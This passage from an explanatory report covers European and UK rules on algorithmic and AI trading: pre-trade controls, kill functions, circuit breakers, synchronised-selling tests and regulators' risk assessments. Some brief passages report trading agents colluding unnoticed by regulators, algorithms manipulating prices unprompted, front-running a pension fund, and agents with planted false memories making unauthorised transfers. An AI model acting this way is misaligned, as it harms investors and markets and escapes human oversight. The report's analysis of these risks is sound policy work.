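A material change is any modification that may alter a program's behaviour, its risk profile or its compliance with the rules. Firms must record and approve every such change, and test the program afterwards. ESMA's examples include a new data feed, a new market and retraining a machine-learning model. However, ESMA says only that it is good practice to "consider" retesting in these cases, which may leave firms room to treat routine retraining as too minor to require it.

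Small changes from routine retraining can add up. Suppose a firm retrains its model every week, and each version sells 2% more than the previous one in the same falling market. No single update looks important, but after a year the model sells 2.8 times as much as the original version. ESMA warned firms to manage this risk. Firms could do so by comparing each new version with the last one they fully tested, instead of with last week's.

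### Checks on each order

Once a program is live, its orders must pass the firm's pre-trade controls before they reach a venue. A price collar blocks orders priced too far from a reference price. Other controls limit an order's value, its number of shares and the number of messages the firm sends. After a strategy has run a set number of times, an execution throttle disables it until a designated staff member switches it back on. Venues must also apply their own price collars and limits on order size.

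Many of these controls existed on paper before the 2022 crash, when a trader overrode hundreds of warnings without reading most of them. ESMA's briefing therefore separates hard blocks from soft blocks. A trader must not be able to override a hard block or get round it by splitting the order. A soft block is a warning at a lower threshold that the trader may dismiss, preferably only after some effort such as retyping the order. RTS 6 allows a firm to send a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, but only if the risk management function verifies it and a designated person authorises it.

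If an execution algorithm splits a large order, the firm must check the whole order as well as the pieces. Otherwise, if the limit is €5 million and somebody enters €500 million by mistake, the algorithm could send the full amount in 10,000 orders of €50,000, each far below the limit. ESMA also expects a running check on the total sent, in case a faulty algorithm gets stuck in a loop and keeps selling after completing the order.

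Much of this guidance came out of a joint review of pre-trade controls by ESMA and national regulators. ESMA (2024) announced the launch of the review in January 2024, and it ended in 2025. *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a summary by the law firm CMS, dates the review to 2022, possibly confusing it with the crash that prompted it. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that most firms had built the controls into their trading and risk management, but that the way they implemented and governed them was often "divergent and not always robust". ESMA now expects trading, risk and compliance staff to set the limits together, test them and count how often they block an order.

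A firm must adjust its market and credit risk limits as changes in prices and liquidity alter the impact of its orders. ESMA also considers it good practice to measure that impact during the day and update the pre-trade controls accordingly. If a firm halves its limits when the order book thins, it will sell more slowly, which helps to slow a price fall. But if the firm is a market maker, it will also post smaller bids, which thins the book further.

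### Watching the program and switching it off

While a firm is sending orders, the trader in charge of the program and risk staff who do not report to that trader must both monitor its algorithmic trading. Their systems must alert them within five seconds of any unanticipated activity, and must also warn them if one of the firm's programs triggers a venue's circuit breaker. Regulators and exchanges must be able to reach these people at any time.

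A trading firm must have a kill function that lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, on every venue, if something goes wrong. To cancel orders selectively, the firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each one. A firm that rents its algorithm from a supplier must also have a kill function, and ESMA adds that the firm must not need the supplier's consent to stop trading.

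Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades, and it can make a crash worse if the cancelled orders are bids. In the French regulator's study of CAC 40 shares, high-frequency traders supplied about 80% of the shares on offer near the best prices. If all of them used their kill functions at once, only a fifth of those shares would remain, and a given sale might move the price about five times as far. RTS 6 requires firms to plan how to shut down a program without creating disorderly trading conditions, but a firm planning its own shutdown cannot know how many market makers will shut down at the same moment.

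Each year the firm must also assess its algorithms, its controls and its compliance with Article 17, and correct any weaknesses. Its risk management function writes a report on the assessment, its internal auditors, if it has any, check the report, and senior management approves it. The assessment includes a stress test with twice as many messages as the firm handled in its busiest period of the past six months. If that period involved 3 million messages, the firm must test its systems with 6 million.

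That test checks only whether the computers can keep up, not whether the trading strategy would help or harm a falling market, so a program that sells efficiently in a crash may pass easily. A firm's record from a crash also drops out of the calculation after six months, so the required test becomes easier after a calm half-year.

### What the exchange adds

A venue has more information than any of its members because it receives all their orders. It must limit how many orders each member can send per second and have enough capacity to handle twice the load of its busiest second in the past five years. RTS 7 also requires it to monitor orders by member and in total, and to look for concentrated flows that could threaten orderly trading. This is the closest the standards come to continuous monitoring for simultaneous selling, but it covers only the venue's own order book, and RTS 7 does not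 define how concentrated the selling must be before the venue acts.

The venue has its own kill function, which can cancel a member's orders if the member asks for help, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the venue or a regulator has suspended the member. It could not be used on these grounds against ten firms that are selling deliberately and within their limits, unless the venue or a regulator suspended them first.

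Circuit breakers respond to the price, whoever is trading. A trading halt stops continuous trading and usually leads to an auction. A price collar lets trading continue but rejects trades outside a permitted range. Either can measure price moves against a dynamic reference price, such as the last trade, to catch a sudden jump, or against a static one, such as the last auction price, to catch a series of small falls.

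### Ten firms that all pass their tests

In an invented example, ten firms each own €15 million of the same share. Each firm's program sells the whole holding over three minutes if the price drops 1% below the opening auction price. As in the earlier example of a feedback loop, selling €10 million normally lowers the price by 0.2%. Each firm tests its program alone, and all ten programs pass with an estimated price drop of 0.3% each.

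One morning, an ordinary sale lowers the price by 1% and the ten programs start to sell. Together they sell €50 million a minute, in orders of €50,000. Market makers then withdraw half their bids, so each €10 million sold now lowers the price by 0.4%. The exchange halts trading if the price falls 5% below the opening auction price.

| Time since the selling began | Price against the opening | Safeguard | What happens |
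|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | −1% | Pre-trade controls | Every order is small and close to the last price, so none is blocked |
| 5 seconds | −1.2% | Firms' alerts | Each program is selling as planned, so there may be no alert |
| 1 minute | −3% | Kill function | A firm that uses it avoids its last €10 million of sales |
| 2 minutes | −5% | Circuit breaker | Trading halts, with €50 million still to sell |

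The firms' orders do not trigger the limits on messages and capacity, because each firm sends fewer than two orders a second and the whole group sends about 17. A dynamic circuit breaker would not trigger either, because each order moves the price by only about 0.002%. The static circuit breaker is the first safeguard to respond to the firms' combined selling, after they have sold €100 million.

If the market makers had left their bids in place, the ten programs would have lowered the price another 3%, leaving it 4% below the opening. The circuit breaker would not have triggered, even though the combined selling would have moved the price ten times as far as any firm had predicted in its tests.

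The reopening price depends on who joins the auction. During the halt, a pension fund can check for news and decide to buy. If enough buyers arrive, they can absorb the remaining €50 million and the price will recover. If other investors take the halt as a sign of trouble and add sell orders, the price may reopen lower.

Only someone who combined the firms' tests could have detected the weakness beforehand. Ten sales of €15 million total €150 million, which would lower the price by 3% in the normal order book and by 6% in the thin one.

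### Whether European halts are coordinated

The remaining sellers may not have to wait for the auction if the share also trades on another platform. If that platform's order book is a quarter as deep as the main exchange's, and trading there stops only at 8% below the opening price, selling less than €19 million would push the price there from 5% to 8% below the opening. The halt on the main exchange would then have moved some of the selling to a platform where the same sales lower the price more.

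European trading venues have no common trigger for circuit breakers. RTS 7 requires every venue to have a working mechanism at all times during trading hours, but each venue calibrates its own and need not publish the exact parameters. Under Article 48 of MiFID II, as adopted in 2014, an exchange that halts trading in a share must notify its regulator if the exchange is important for that share's liquidity, so that regulators can decide together whether other venues should stop too. People make that decision, and in the example the second platform's price could reach its own limit in less than half a minute if the ten programs kept up their pace.

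Trading venues are indirectly linked in some ways. Dark pools that take their prices from the main order book lose their reference price when that book halts. Some price collars also use the best bid and offer across European venues, so a price fall on one venue can affect the range permitted on another.

The recent revision of MiFID II requires ESMA to write a technical standard on calibrating circuit breakers, instead of guidelines. ESMA completed its draft in April 2025. Under the draft, venues with order books would normally need both static and dynamic circuit breakers, and a venue that wanted only one kind would have to convince its regulator that one was enough. Each venue would review its method at least once a year, taking account of a share's liquidity and volatility, how often the mechanism had been triggered, and conditions in related markets. It would publish how the mechanism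 works and report the details to its regulator on a standard form.

The draft circuit-breaker standard should make the mechanisms more consistent, but it would not make them act together, because a market can take account of another without halting whenever the other does. The standard is not binding until the Commission adopts it. The Commission has postponed 115 less essential financial measures until at least October 2027, but the circuit-breaker standard does not appear in the list in CMS's *Commission letter on de-prioritisation of financial services level 2*.

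ESMA also dropped a proposal to make venues publish each year how often their circuit breakers were triggered. Several respondents had argued that such figures could undermine confidence or help manipulators. Those are reasonable concerns about very detailed data, but the decision will make it harder for outside researchers to tell whether the halts work.

### Evidence that halts help, and that they can backfire

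A trading halt helps most when there are buyers but they need time, as with the five-second pause in the US flash crash of 2010. In Paris after the Brexit vote, halts did not prevent a large fall that followed real news, nor were they meant to. Neither case shows what would have happened without a halt.

Halts on individual securities can also disrupt arbitrage between markets. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted trading almost 1,300 times, in more than 470 shares and exchange-traded products. Arbitrageurs who bought an underpriced fund could not rely on being able to sell the shares it held, and many funds traded well below the value of their holdings that morning.

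Another objection is that traders may sell faster because they expect a halt, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose a share is 4% down and an investor must sell €10 million of it today. Trading will stop at 5% down, and he expects it to reopen at 7% down. Selling now instead of after the halt would save him about €300,000. If many investors make the same calculation, their selling triggers the halt. A learning program could pick up the same behaviour in training.

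In January 2016, a new rule in China paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in an index of large companies, and closed the markets for the day after a 7% fall. The index hit both limits on two of the first four trading days of the year, each time falling from the first to the second within minutes of trading resuming. The regulator then suspended the rule. The two limits were unusually close together and investors had other reasons to sell, so the episode is better evidence against that design than against halts in general.

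### ESMA's advice on AI, and the AI Act

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI, so the same safeguards apply whether an algorithm uses a neural network or a few handwritten rules. ESMA's briefing adds advice on how to apply them. Regulators should check whether a firm's yearly assessment covers its use of AI, and the firm must be able to explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions. When the firm sets pre-trade controls, it should consider the risks from trading signals that come from reinforcement learning, neural networks or generative AI, even if the program that turns those signals into orders doesn't use AI.

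That last point applies to the most common arrangement at the Dutch firms described earlier, in which a learned forecast feeds a fixed trading rule. But the advice covers only the risk from one firm's signals, not whether competitors' models are producing the same signal.

ESMA (2026) called the briefing a "nonbinding convergence tool", and national regulators can depart from it without explaining why. The underlying duties in MiFID II and RTS 6 remain binding.

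The EU's AI Act adds little to these safeguards. It bans some uses of AI, imposes strict duties on high-risk uses, requires disclosure for some others and leaves the rest alone. In ESMA's reading, algorithmic trading is not currently a high-risk use, although the list of high-risk uses comes up for review every year. The financial uses on the list, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, can directly harm individuals. Disclosure duties may apply to a trading system that deals directly with people, such as a chatbot that discusses a client's order, but would not apply to a program that only sends orders to an exchange.

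Classifying algorithmic trading as high-risk under the EU AI Act would bring more documentation and outside scrutiny, but it would not necessarily address simultaneous selling. The Act's assessments cover one AI system at a time, much like those under RTS 6.

The United Kingdom kept its own copies of RTS 6 and RTS 7 when it left the EU, so most duties of UK firms and venues are similar to those in the EU. The AI Act, ESMA's briefing and the recent revision of MiFID II are not part of UK law. UK regulators can therefore change their circuit breaker rules separately, which makes it harder to coordinate a halt in shares that trade in both London and the EU.

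### Testing for synchronised behaviour

The AFM proposed in April 2026 that firms stress-test AI models for synchronised behaviour, building on the tests that RTS 6 already requires. It also advised supervisors to examine interactions between models as well as individual strategies. It did not set out a test in detail, but there are at least two ways to design one.

A firm could add simulated competitors to its test and give some of them copies of its program. In the example above, testing ten copies together would reveal the 3% fall that testing one missed. This would cost little, and the firm would not have to reveal anything to competitors. However, the copies behave exactly like the firm's own program, so the test is too pessimistic if real competitors would buy, and it misses harmful interactions between different programs.

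Alternatively, a regulator could give every large firm the same scenario, collect the orders their programs would send and add them up. This would use the real programs and keep them confidential. It would cost more, because firms would need comparable test systems and the regulator would need staff to interpret the results. Adding up the orders would also capture only the first round of selling. To find out how the programs respond to one another, the regulator would have to feed the resulting price back to the firms and repeat the exercise several times.

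Any such test could become outdated when a firm retrains its model. Firms might also tune their programs to pass the official scenario, and if they all did so in the same way, the test could make the programs more alike. Changing the scenarios without notice would reduce that problem.

A regulator would then need a way to respond to a bad result. No firm in the example has broken a rule, and telling all ten to sell at a different fixed price level would only replace one common trigger with another. One option is to give the programs varied risk limits, which halved losses in Kohli's simulation of investment agents. A firm might object that it chose its limit for good reasons and that a looser one would expose it to larger losses. Slower selling has a similar drawback, because the firm carries the risk for longer.

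### A named sponsor for every agent

The AFM also wants every AI agent that can send, change, route or cancel orders to have a "sponsor-of-record", either a person or a legal entity such as a company. If the agent creates other agents, they would inherit its regulatory status. The AFM is looking ahead here, because brokers and exchanges currently control access to the market.

Much of this already exists for agents that trade through regulated firms. A firm must be able to trace each of its orders to an algorithm and to a trader, desk or client, and a firm that gives clients direct access to a venue is responsible for their compliance with the rules. The sponsor would matter more if an agent had created so many others that nobody could tell who controlled them, or if agents traded directly with one another on an unofficial platform. The AFM notes that such a platform might need authorisation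 as a trading venue.

A register of sponsors would help an exchange quickly find the person responsible for an agent in an emergency, and help a court decide who should pay for a manipulated price. It would do little to prevent a fall caused by many agents together. Ten agents with ten named sponsors can still sell at the same time, and each sponsor could truthfully say that their agent had moved the price by only 0.3%. The main burdens would be keeping records of short-lived agents and pursuing sponsors outside the EU.

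### Stopping the whole market

In her speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) asked whether the authorities should be able to restrict or halt trading across the whole market if flawed AI models set off a crash, much as a circuit breaker does on a single venue. She presented this as a question to explore through simulations, not as a plan for a new rule. Another question she raised for simulations was whether designers could build public policy objectives into agents' goals.

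The United States has a market-wide circuit breaker for shares. Trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous close, pauses again if the fall reaches 13%, and stops for the day at 20%. Falls of 7% paused trading four times in March 2020. The trigger is the level of the index, so nobody has to establish whether AI caused the fall before trading pauses.

A European market-wide halt would close the gap between venues in the worked example, since sellers could not move to a thinner platform. It would also give buyers time to act when many shares are falling together, which is when French market makers tended to join the selling instead of absorbing it. But it would block every buyer along with the faulty programs. Funds might be unable to raise cash for investors who wanted to leave, and traders who owed payments on losing positions would have to find the money elsewhere.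 They might sell bonds or foreign shares, which would spread the disturbance. Investors would also have a stronger reason to sell before a halt began, because no other venue would remain open.

A narrower measure would stop only AI trading programs and leave other traders free to buy. Venues would need to know which orders came from these programs, but the algorithm codes on orders do not identify which algorithms use machine learning. Even with better labels, removing every order involving AI might remove many of the remaining bids, because market makers also use machine-learning models.

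Somebody would also have to decide when to stop the market. An automatic rule is fast and predictable, but traders can anticipate it, and a manipulator might try to trigger it. Officials could judge whether a fall reflected real news, but they would need information from several venues and countries within minutes. Breeden argued that the authorities must consider whether the financial system can "observe and contain" the behaviour of AI agents. Europe's venues would first need a way to combine their order data during a fall, because otherwise officials would have little information beyond the falling price.

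## How authorities judge the risk

European authorities agree that many AI systems could react to the same event in the same way and deepen a fall in prices. None of them says that AI trading already threatens the whole financial system. They differ over how soon it could and whether current rules would be adequate.

The AFM and ESMA gave their views in the spring of 2026. In the UK, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for risks to the financial system as a whole, judges the risk. Its April assessment is in the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). Tobias Adrian, who heads the capital markets department of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), spoke in June at a European Central Bank (ECB) conference. In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026), Adrian was more worried about other markets than about shares.

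| Authority | How likely? | How soon? | Main evidence | Are present rules enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFM | Similar models make crashes more likely under stress | Some weaknesses are emerging now, but few agents trade on their own | Academic research, examples and its own earlier study | Unclear; it wants a debate about further powers |
| ESMA | No estimate for AI trading | Little AI in core investment work so far | Survey of about 730 firms | Yes for now, with added guidance |
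| Bank of England | No systemic risk yet from advanced AI | Risks could grow rapidly | Surveys and talks with firms | Under review |
| Adrian | Possible in a bad scenario | No date | Reasoning, without data on trading agents | Doubtful in less liquid markets |

No authority gives a probability, and "AI" means different things in different rows. The FPC's April judgement was about advanced forms such as generative AI and agents, so it does not settle whether the forecasting models that high-frequency traders already use could make them sell together. The AFM's concern covers those models too, which is one reason its report sounds more urgent.

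### Why the AFM and ESMA sound so different

In March, ESMA said that existing rules for the sector "seem fit for purpose". A month later the AFM called correlated models a structural weakness of the market. The two statements conflict less than they appear to, because ESMA was assessing the rules and the AFM was describing the market.

ESMA's assessment of the rules covered every use of AI at securities firms, including translation, drafting and customer chatbots. About 87% of the uses that firms reported were purely internal. ESMA listed the main risks as data quality, unreliable output, models that nobody can explain, security and dependence on suppliers. A firm can check for all of these in its own systems and contracts, but the list omits the risk that competing firms' models react to one another. ESMA's assessment is therefore a weak answer to the AFM. The survey behind it also reached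 few of the large algorithmic traders.

ESMA qualified its conclusion with the words "as of today" and promised to keep monitoring. There is some doubt about how fast things will change, because ESMA reports its survey results inconsistently. In one place, it says 50% of firms plan to invest more in AI by 2027 and 20% plan to invest the same amount. In another, it says 70% plan to invest more, which seems to be the sum of the two groups.

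The AFM describes three weaknesses that could make a crash worse. AI trading needs a lot of data and computing power, so a few firms may come to dominate it. Those firms may use similar models. Many models may also draw on the same news feeds and social media, where someone could spread false stories.

Concentration can create risk even if the dominant firms are careful. When only a few large firms trade a share, each may learn to recognise the others from their orders and adapt to them. Their orders then reveal less about what the share is worth, so other investors learn less from the price. The AFM also points out that models learn from past data, while markets behave differently in a crisis.

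The AFM's main example of false information moving share prices is the tariff rumour of April 2025. It also cites evidence from outside share trading. An analysis of 680 million citations by AI systems found that they often rely on sites such as Reddit, where anybody can post. In experiments, attackers planted false memories in agents that trade cryptocurrency, and the agents then made unauthorised transfers. This evidence gives trading firms good reason to check their inputs, but it doesn't show how many European share-trading programs read such sources, or how much money would be traded in response to a false post.

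The AFM also describes a slower way for AI to weaken the market. Suppose a pension fund spends a day buying a large holding in small pieces. A learning program detects the steady buying, buys ahead of the fund's remaining orders and sells to the fund at a higher price. If this happens often enough, the fund moves its orders to dark pools or the closing auction. Each investor that does this leaves fewer orders in the open order book, so the next burst of selling moves the price further.

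The damage would be easy to miss because none of the steps requires a crash or a faulty program. But the AFM presents this as a concern for discussion and has not measured it. Continuous trading on open order books has lost share since 2022, though causes other than AI, such as funds' preference for the closing price, could explain the decline.

The same report also gives reasons for optimism. A market maker loses money when it trades with someone better informed. Better forecasts reduce that risk, so it can offer narrower spreads and keep trading in volatile periods when, the AFM says, human traders would have stepped back. The evidence from French shares is consistent with both the optimism and the concern, since market makers there supported prices when a few shares fell but joined the selling when many fell.

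### Who speaks for the EU as a whole

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), chaired by ECB president Christine Lagarde, has a wider remit than the AFM or ESMA because it compares threats across banks, funds and markets. It can issue warnings and recommendations but cannot impose rules on trading firms.

In the programme for its October conference, the ESRB (2026) wrote that many emerging threats originate outside traditional financial intermediation. This could include AI trading, but the statement does not rank it against other threats. The ESRB's scientific committee has studied AI and systemic risk, and the ECB's research bulletin published the experiment in which learning programs withdrew from a sound fund. An official judgement might draw on both, but the committee advises the ESRB and the bulletin presents researchers' work, so neither should count as an official decision that there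 is a threat.

### How the Bank of England's view changed

The Bank of England has assessed this risk repeatedly, and its assessments have changed over time. In April 2025 its Financial Policy Committee (FPC) chose four areas to watch: greater use of AI in financial markets, AI in the main decisions of banks and insurers, dependence on AI suppliers, and cyberattacks.

That October, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time. The reporter Les Commons writes in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Hall mentioned herding and closer links between important markets as possible future risks. If the Bank found a problem, it would usually talk to the firms involved first and then to regulators.

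In April 2026 the FPC still saw no systemic risk from the way firms were using advanced AI, but it now expected the risk to increase, "potentially rapidly", because more firms planned to use the technology. It asked the Bank and the FCA to do further work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

The Bank's tone changed more noticeably at the end of June, when Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, said its frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She added that firms could not realistically have a person approve everything an agent does. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* described this as a possible break with years of insistence that existing frameworks were sufficient. Breeden herself said, more tentatively, that regulators must "keep asking" whether rules that treat all technologies alike are still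 enough.

A week later, the FPC published its next assessment, the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026). Its headline judgements on AI dealt with the high share prices and growing debts of AI companies, and with models that can find and exploit weaknesses in software. None of the headline judgements was about trading agents.

In November, Hall gave a stronger warning. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reported Hall's view that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. The warning adds collusion and the loss of liquidity to the earlier worry about herding. It is consistent with the evidence Hall gave a year earlier, which was about the risk at that time.

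In its latest assessment, two weeks later, the FPC still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee wanted safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority and independence. It also warned that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving institutions and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent did what its owner intended.

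A new survey by the Bank and the FCA gives some support to the word "limited". Only 2% of the firms that answered in full had deployed agents with broad autonomy. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) puts the number of full responses at 105, so that is about two firms. The survey covered financial services generally, and the figure does not show whether either firm's agents trade shares. The risk would also depend greatly on whether one of them was a large market maker.

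In November the Bank was again more worried about other risks than about trading agents. Milliken and Seers reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that its half-yearly stability report emphasised AI companies' debts, "stretched" share valuations and cyber risk. But these risks could coincide with the one from trading systems. In July the FPC warned that bets on rising prices and borrowing by hedge funds could amplify a fall in AI companies' shares. If trading programs follow the same trend, they would add to the selling. Disappointing profits could then start a fall that similar programs amplify.

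### The IMF's concern about less liquid markets

Adrian notes that models already do much of the trading in liquid markets such as shares and foreign exchange, where circuit breakers and kill switches have helped to contain stress. The danger is that fast automated trading will spread to markets with fewer buyers and weaker safeguards, particularly those where dealers trade directly with clients instead of through an exchange.

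Trouble in another market can reach large European companies' shares through investors who hold assets in both markets, even though the exchanges where those shares trade must have circuit breakers. For example, a hypothetical fund owns €60 million of corporate bonds and €40 million of large companies' shares when its investors ask for €10 million back. Automated selling has just disrupted the bond market, so selling €10 million of bonds would cost the fund 3%, or €300,000. Selling the same amount of shares would cost 0.1%, or €10,000, so the fund sells shares. If many funds do the same, share prices fall even though no share-trading program started the trouble.

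Adrian also describes how generative AI can affect markets even if language models never become fast enough to trade. They make development more efficient by helping people write and test trading strategies, so firms can introduce a new strategy sooner and remove it sooner if it performs badly. But a removed strategy may have been posting bids, and if several firms remove similar strategies after the same bad hour, those bids all disappear. The fast programs might also come to resemble one another because the same few models helped to write them. Adrian does not make this last argument, and nobody seems to have measured the effect.

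Adrian warns that agents trading with one another could collude or behave strategically in ways that increase systemic risk. Regulators might not notice, because the strategies could change quickly and would be hard to follow in real time. The speech gives no example from a live market. Adrian concludes that policymakers should accompany innovation with strong supervision rather than slow it down.

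The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national authorities and international standard-setters, has concentrated on what each firm should do. CNA reported that in June the FSB urged stronger protections because AI agents create a particular problem for the people overseeing them. Business Quarter mentions 12 FSB practices for responsible AI adoption, on areas such as management oversight, testing and incident handling. The FSB cannot make law, so these practices take effect only if national authorities and firms adopt them.

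### Findings, scenarios and proposals

The authorities' documents mix reports on current practice with warnings about the future, and a reader can easily take one for the other.

| Statement | Made by | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous trading by AI agents is not widespread | AFM | Finding about April 2026 |
| Firms' use of advanced AI does not yet present systemic risk | Bank of England | Judgement about early 2026 |
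| Trading models amplified the American market swing of April 2025 | AFM | Inference without published order data |
| Investors abandon public exchanges within ten years | AFM | Thought experiment |
| Trading agents collude and regulators fail to notice | Adrian | Scenario |
| Firms should test whether their models act in step | AFM | Proposal |
| Authorities might need the power to halt the whole market | Breeden | Question for research |

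The most dramatic assessment is a ten-year scenario from the AFM in which learning algorithms manipulate prices without being told to, supervisors cannot keep up, and large investors retreat to private deals. In its optimistic counterpart, agents refuse to place manipulative orders and prices are remarkably accurate. The AFM uses the two scenarios to mark the limits of what might happen and says neither is a realistic endpoint, so quoting the first as a forecast would misrepresent the report.

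Breeden said in her speech that AI agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they respond alike to the same triggers. That is a serious concern, but a good deal milder than the headline of The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, which opened with a warning that agents risk causing a "market meltdown". In the passage the article went on to quote, Breeden used those words while describing a safeguard that might be useful if faulty models ever caused a meltdown.

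The authorities' agreement adds little to the experiments and trading data behind it, because they do not reach their views independently. The AFM's bibliography lists a 2024 speech by Hall, the FPC's April 2025 paper on AI, an IMF chapter from October 2024, and Colliard and colleagues' simulation of market makers. When several authorities warn of herding or collusion, they may be relying on the same few models and on one another's reading of them. Their agreement does show that informed officials find the argument convincing.

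### Do the authorities overstate the risk?

The industry's case rests mainly on current practice. Members of FMSB, the industry body for wholesale markets, mostly use AI as one input to a larger trading system, and the industry argues that the controls already applied to that system also catch the AI's mistakes. Other financial firms have made a similar point to regulators about the rules in general. When the Bank and the FCA asked for views in 2022, many respondents saw no regulatory barriers to using AI safely, according to *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). Banks and insurers have also welcomed the Bank's flexible approach.

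These firms know their own systems better than any regulator, but they would bear the cost of new rules. A firm that says its controls work is usually talking about its own orders, and it cannot know what its competitors' programs will do at the same moment.

Some academic results support the sceptics more directly, although the researchers did not set out to criticise the authorities. Benos and colleagues found that when British high-frequency traders bought or sold together, they were mostly responding to real information. In Hansen and Lee's experiment at the Federal Reserve, language models followed the crowd less often than finance professionals did. These results are evidence against the assumption that similar programs must be dangerous. They might have been different in a crisis in which many agents read the same news, which is the case the authorities fear and which neither study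 tested.

The authorities also do not fully explain how a brief fall in prices would become systemic, which would require the damage to last or spread. The AFM mentions flash crashes, liquidity squeezes and a loss of confidence, but does not say how large a crash would have to be to harm companies or households. The FPC comes closer to an explanation with its warning about fast withdrawals, because a bank or fund that runs short of cash may fail or have to sell assets, and a rebound in share prices does not undo that. However, the committee's example concerns deposits and investments in general, and the committee gives no estimate for share trading.

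Overstating the risk would also do harm. If a rule discouraged market makers from using better forecasts, they might offer wider spreads or withdraw earlier in a volatile market. The order book would then be thinner when prices fell, which the rule was meant to prevent.

### Do they act too slowly?

The best-known criticism from the other side came from the Treasury Committee, the British MPs who scrutinise the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA. In January 2026 it accused the Bank and the FCA of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to "potential serious harm", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. Its chair, Meg Hillier, did not believe the financial sector was prepared for a major AI incident.

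The committee wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for a market shock caused by AI. It also wanted the Treasury to designate the main AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026. Designation would let the financial authorities oversee the services these companies provide to the financial sector.

In a letter of 1 April, Breeden rejected the "wait and see" description and listed guidance on managing models, regular surveys, meetings with firms, a joint group of officials and industry experts, and international work. She agreed that stress tests were valuable. The Bank was preparing scenarios of how AI might affect the economy and markets, adding AI to its tests of cyber defences, and working on simulations of herding by trading agents.

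The letter shows that the Bank was working on AI, but it only partly answers the criticism. The MPs had asked for something that would prepare firms, whereas most of the work it lists helps the authorities to understand AI. A simulation with artificial portfolio managers may teach the Bank what causes herding, but it does not test whether a real trading firm is ready for it. Breeden did not promise a test in which firms put their own trading systems through a common AI shock.

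Hillier was pleased that the Bank was acting "to some extent" but puzzled by the Treasury's apparent inaction, according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). Treasury minister Lucy Rigby told the committee that the government expected to make its first designations in 2026.

Designation would deal with only part of the risk from trading systems. If many market makers' agents depend on one provider and its service fails, their bids could vanish together. Closer oversight might prevent that, but it would not stop agents that are working normally from all selling at once.

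The FCA does not think it needs more powers yet. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the same committee in October that the priority was to make full use of the existing ones. According to Legal 500, the FCA also plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses. That could reveal problems before they cause a crash, but a firm reports an incident when something has gone wrong with its own system. If ten firms' programs sell together and each works as designed, none of the firms may think it has anything to report.

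The slow pace of past rules on algorithmic trading supports the critics' case better than any single letter does. ESMA published its guidance on pre-trade controls in February 2026, 45 months after the Nordic flash crash that led to the underlying review. Breeden said in June that the length of software task AI models can complete was doubling about every four months in 2024, and perhaps faster since. At that rate, it would double 11 times in 45 months, making the tasks about 2,000 times as long. Being able to complete long software tasks does not give a model permission to trade, and firms may adopt agents much more slowly than the technology improves. Even so, a regulator that needs almost four years to respond cannot safely wait until agents are common.

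The AFM wants clear accountability standards before firms deploy trading agents on a large scale. The FPC wants safeguards to develop as the agents become more independent. Although the FPC's approach sounds proportionate, the safeguards will arrive two years late if adoption takes one year and a new rule takes three.

Acting early also has a drawback, because the authorities might regulate the wrong technology. In 2022 the Dutch trading firms in the AFM's study thought reinforcement learning might become promising, and few people expected agents built on language models. A detailed rule written that year would probably have focused on programs that learn by trial and error, and might barely have covered agents that act on written instructions. Rules about what a program does in the market, such as how fast it may sell, would not become outdated as easily as rules about how it was built.
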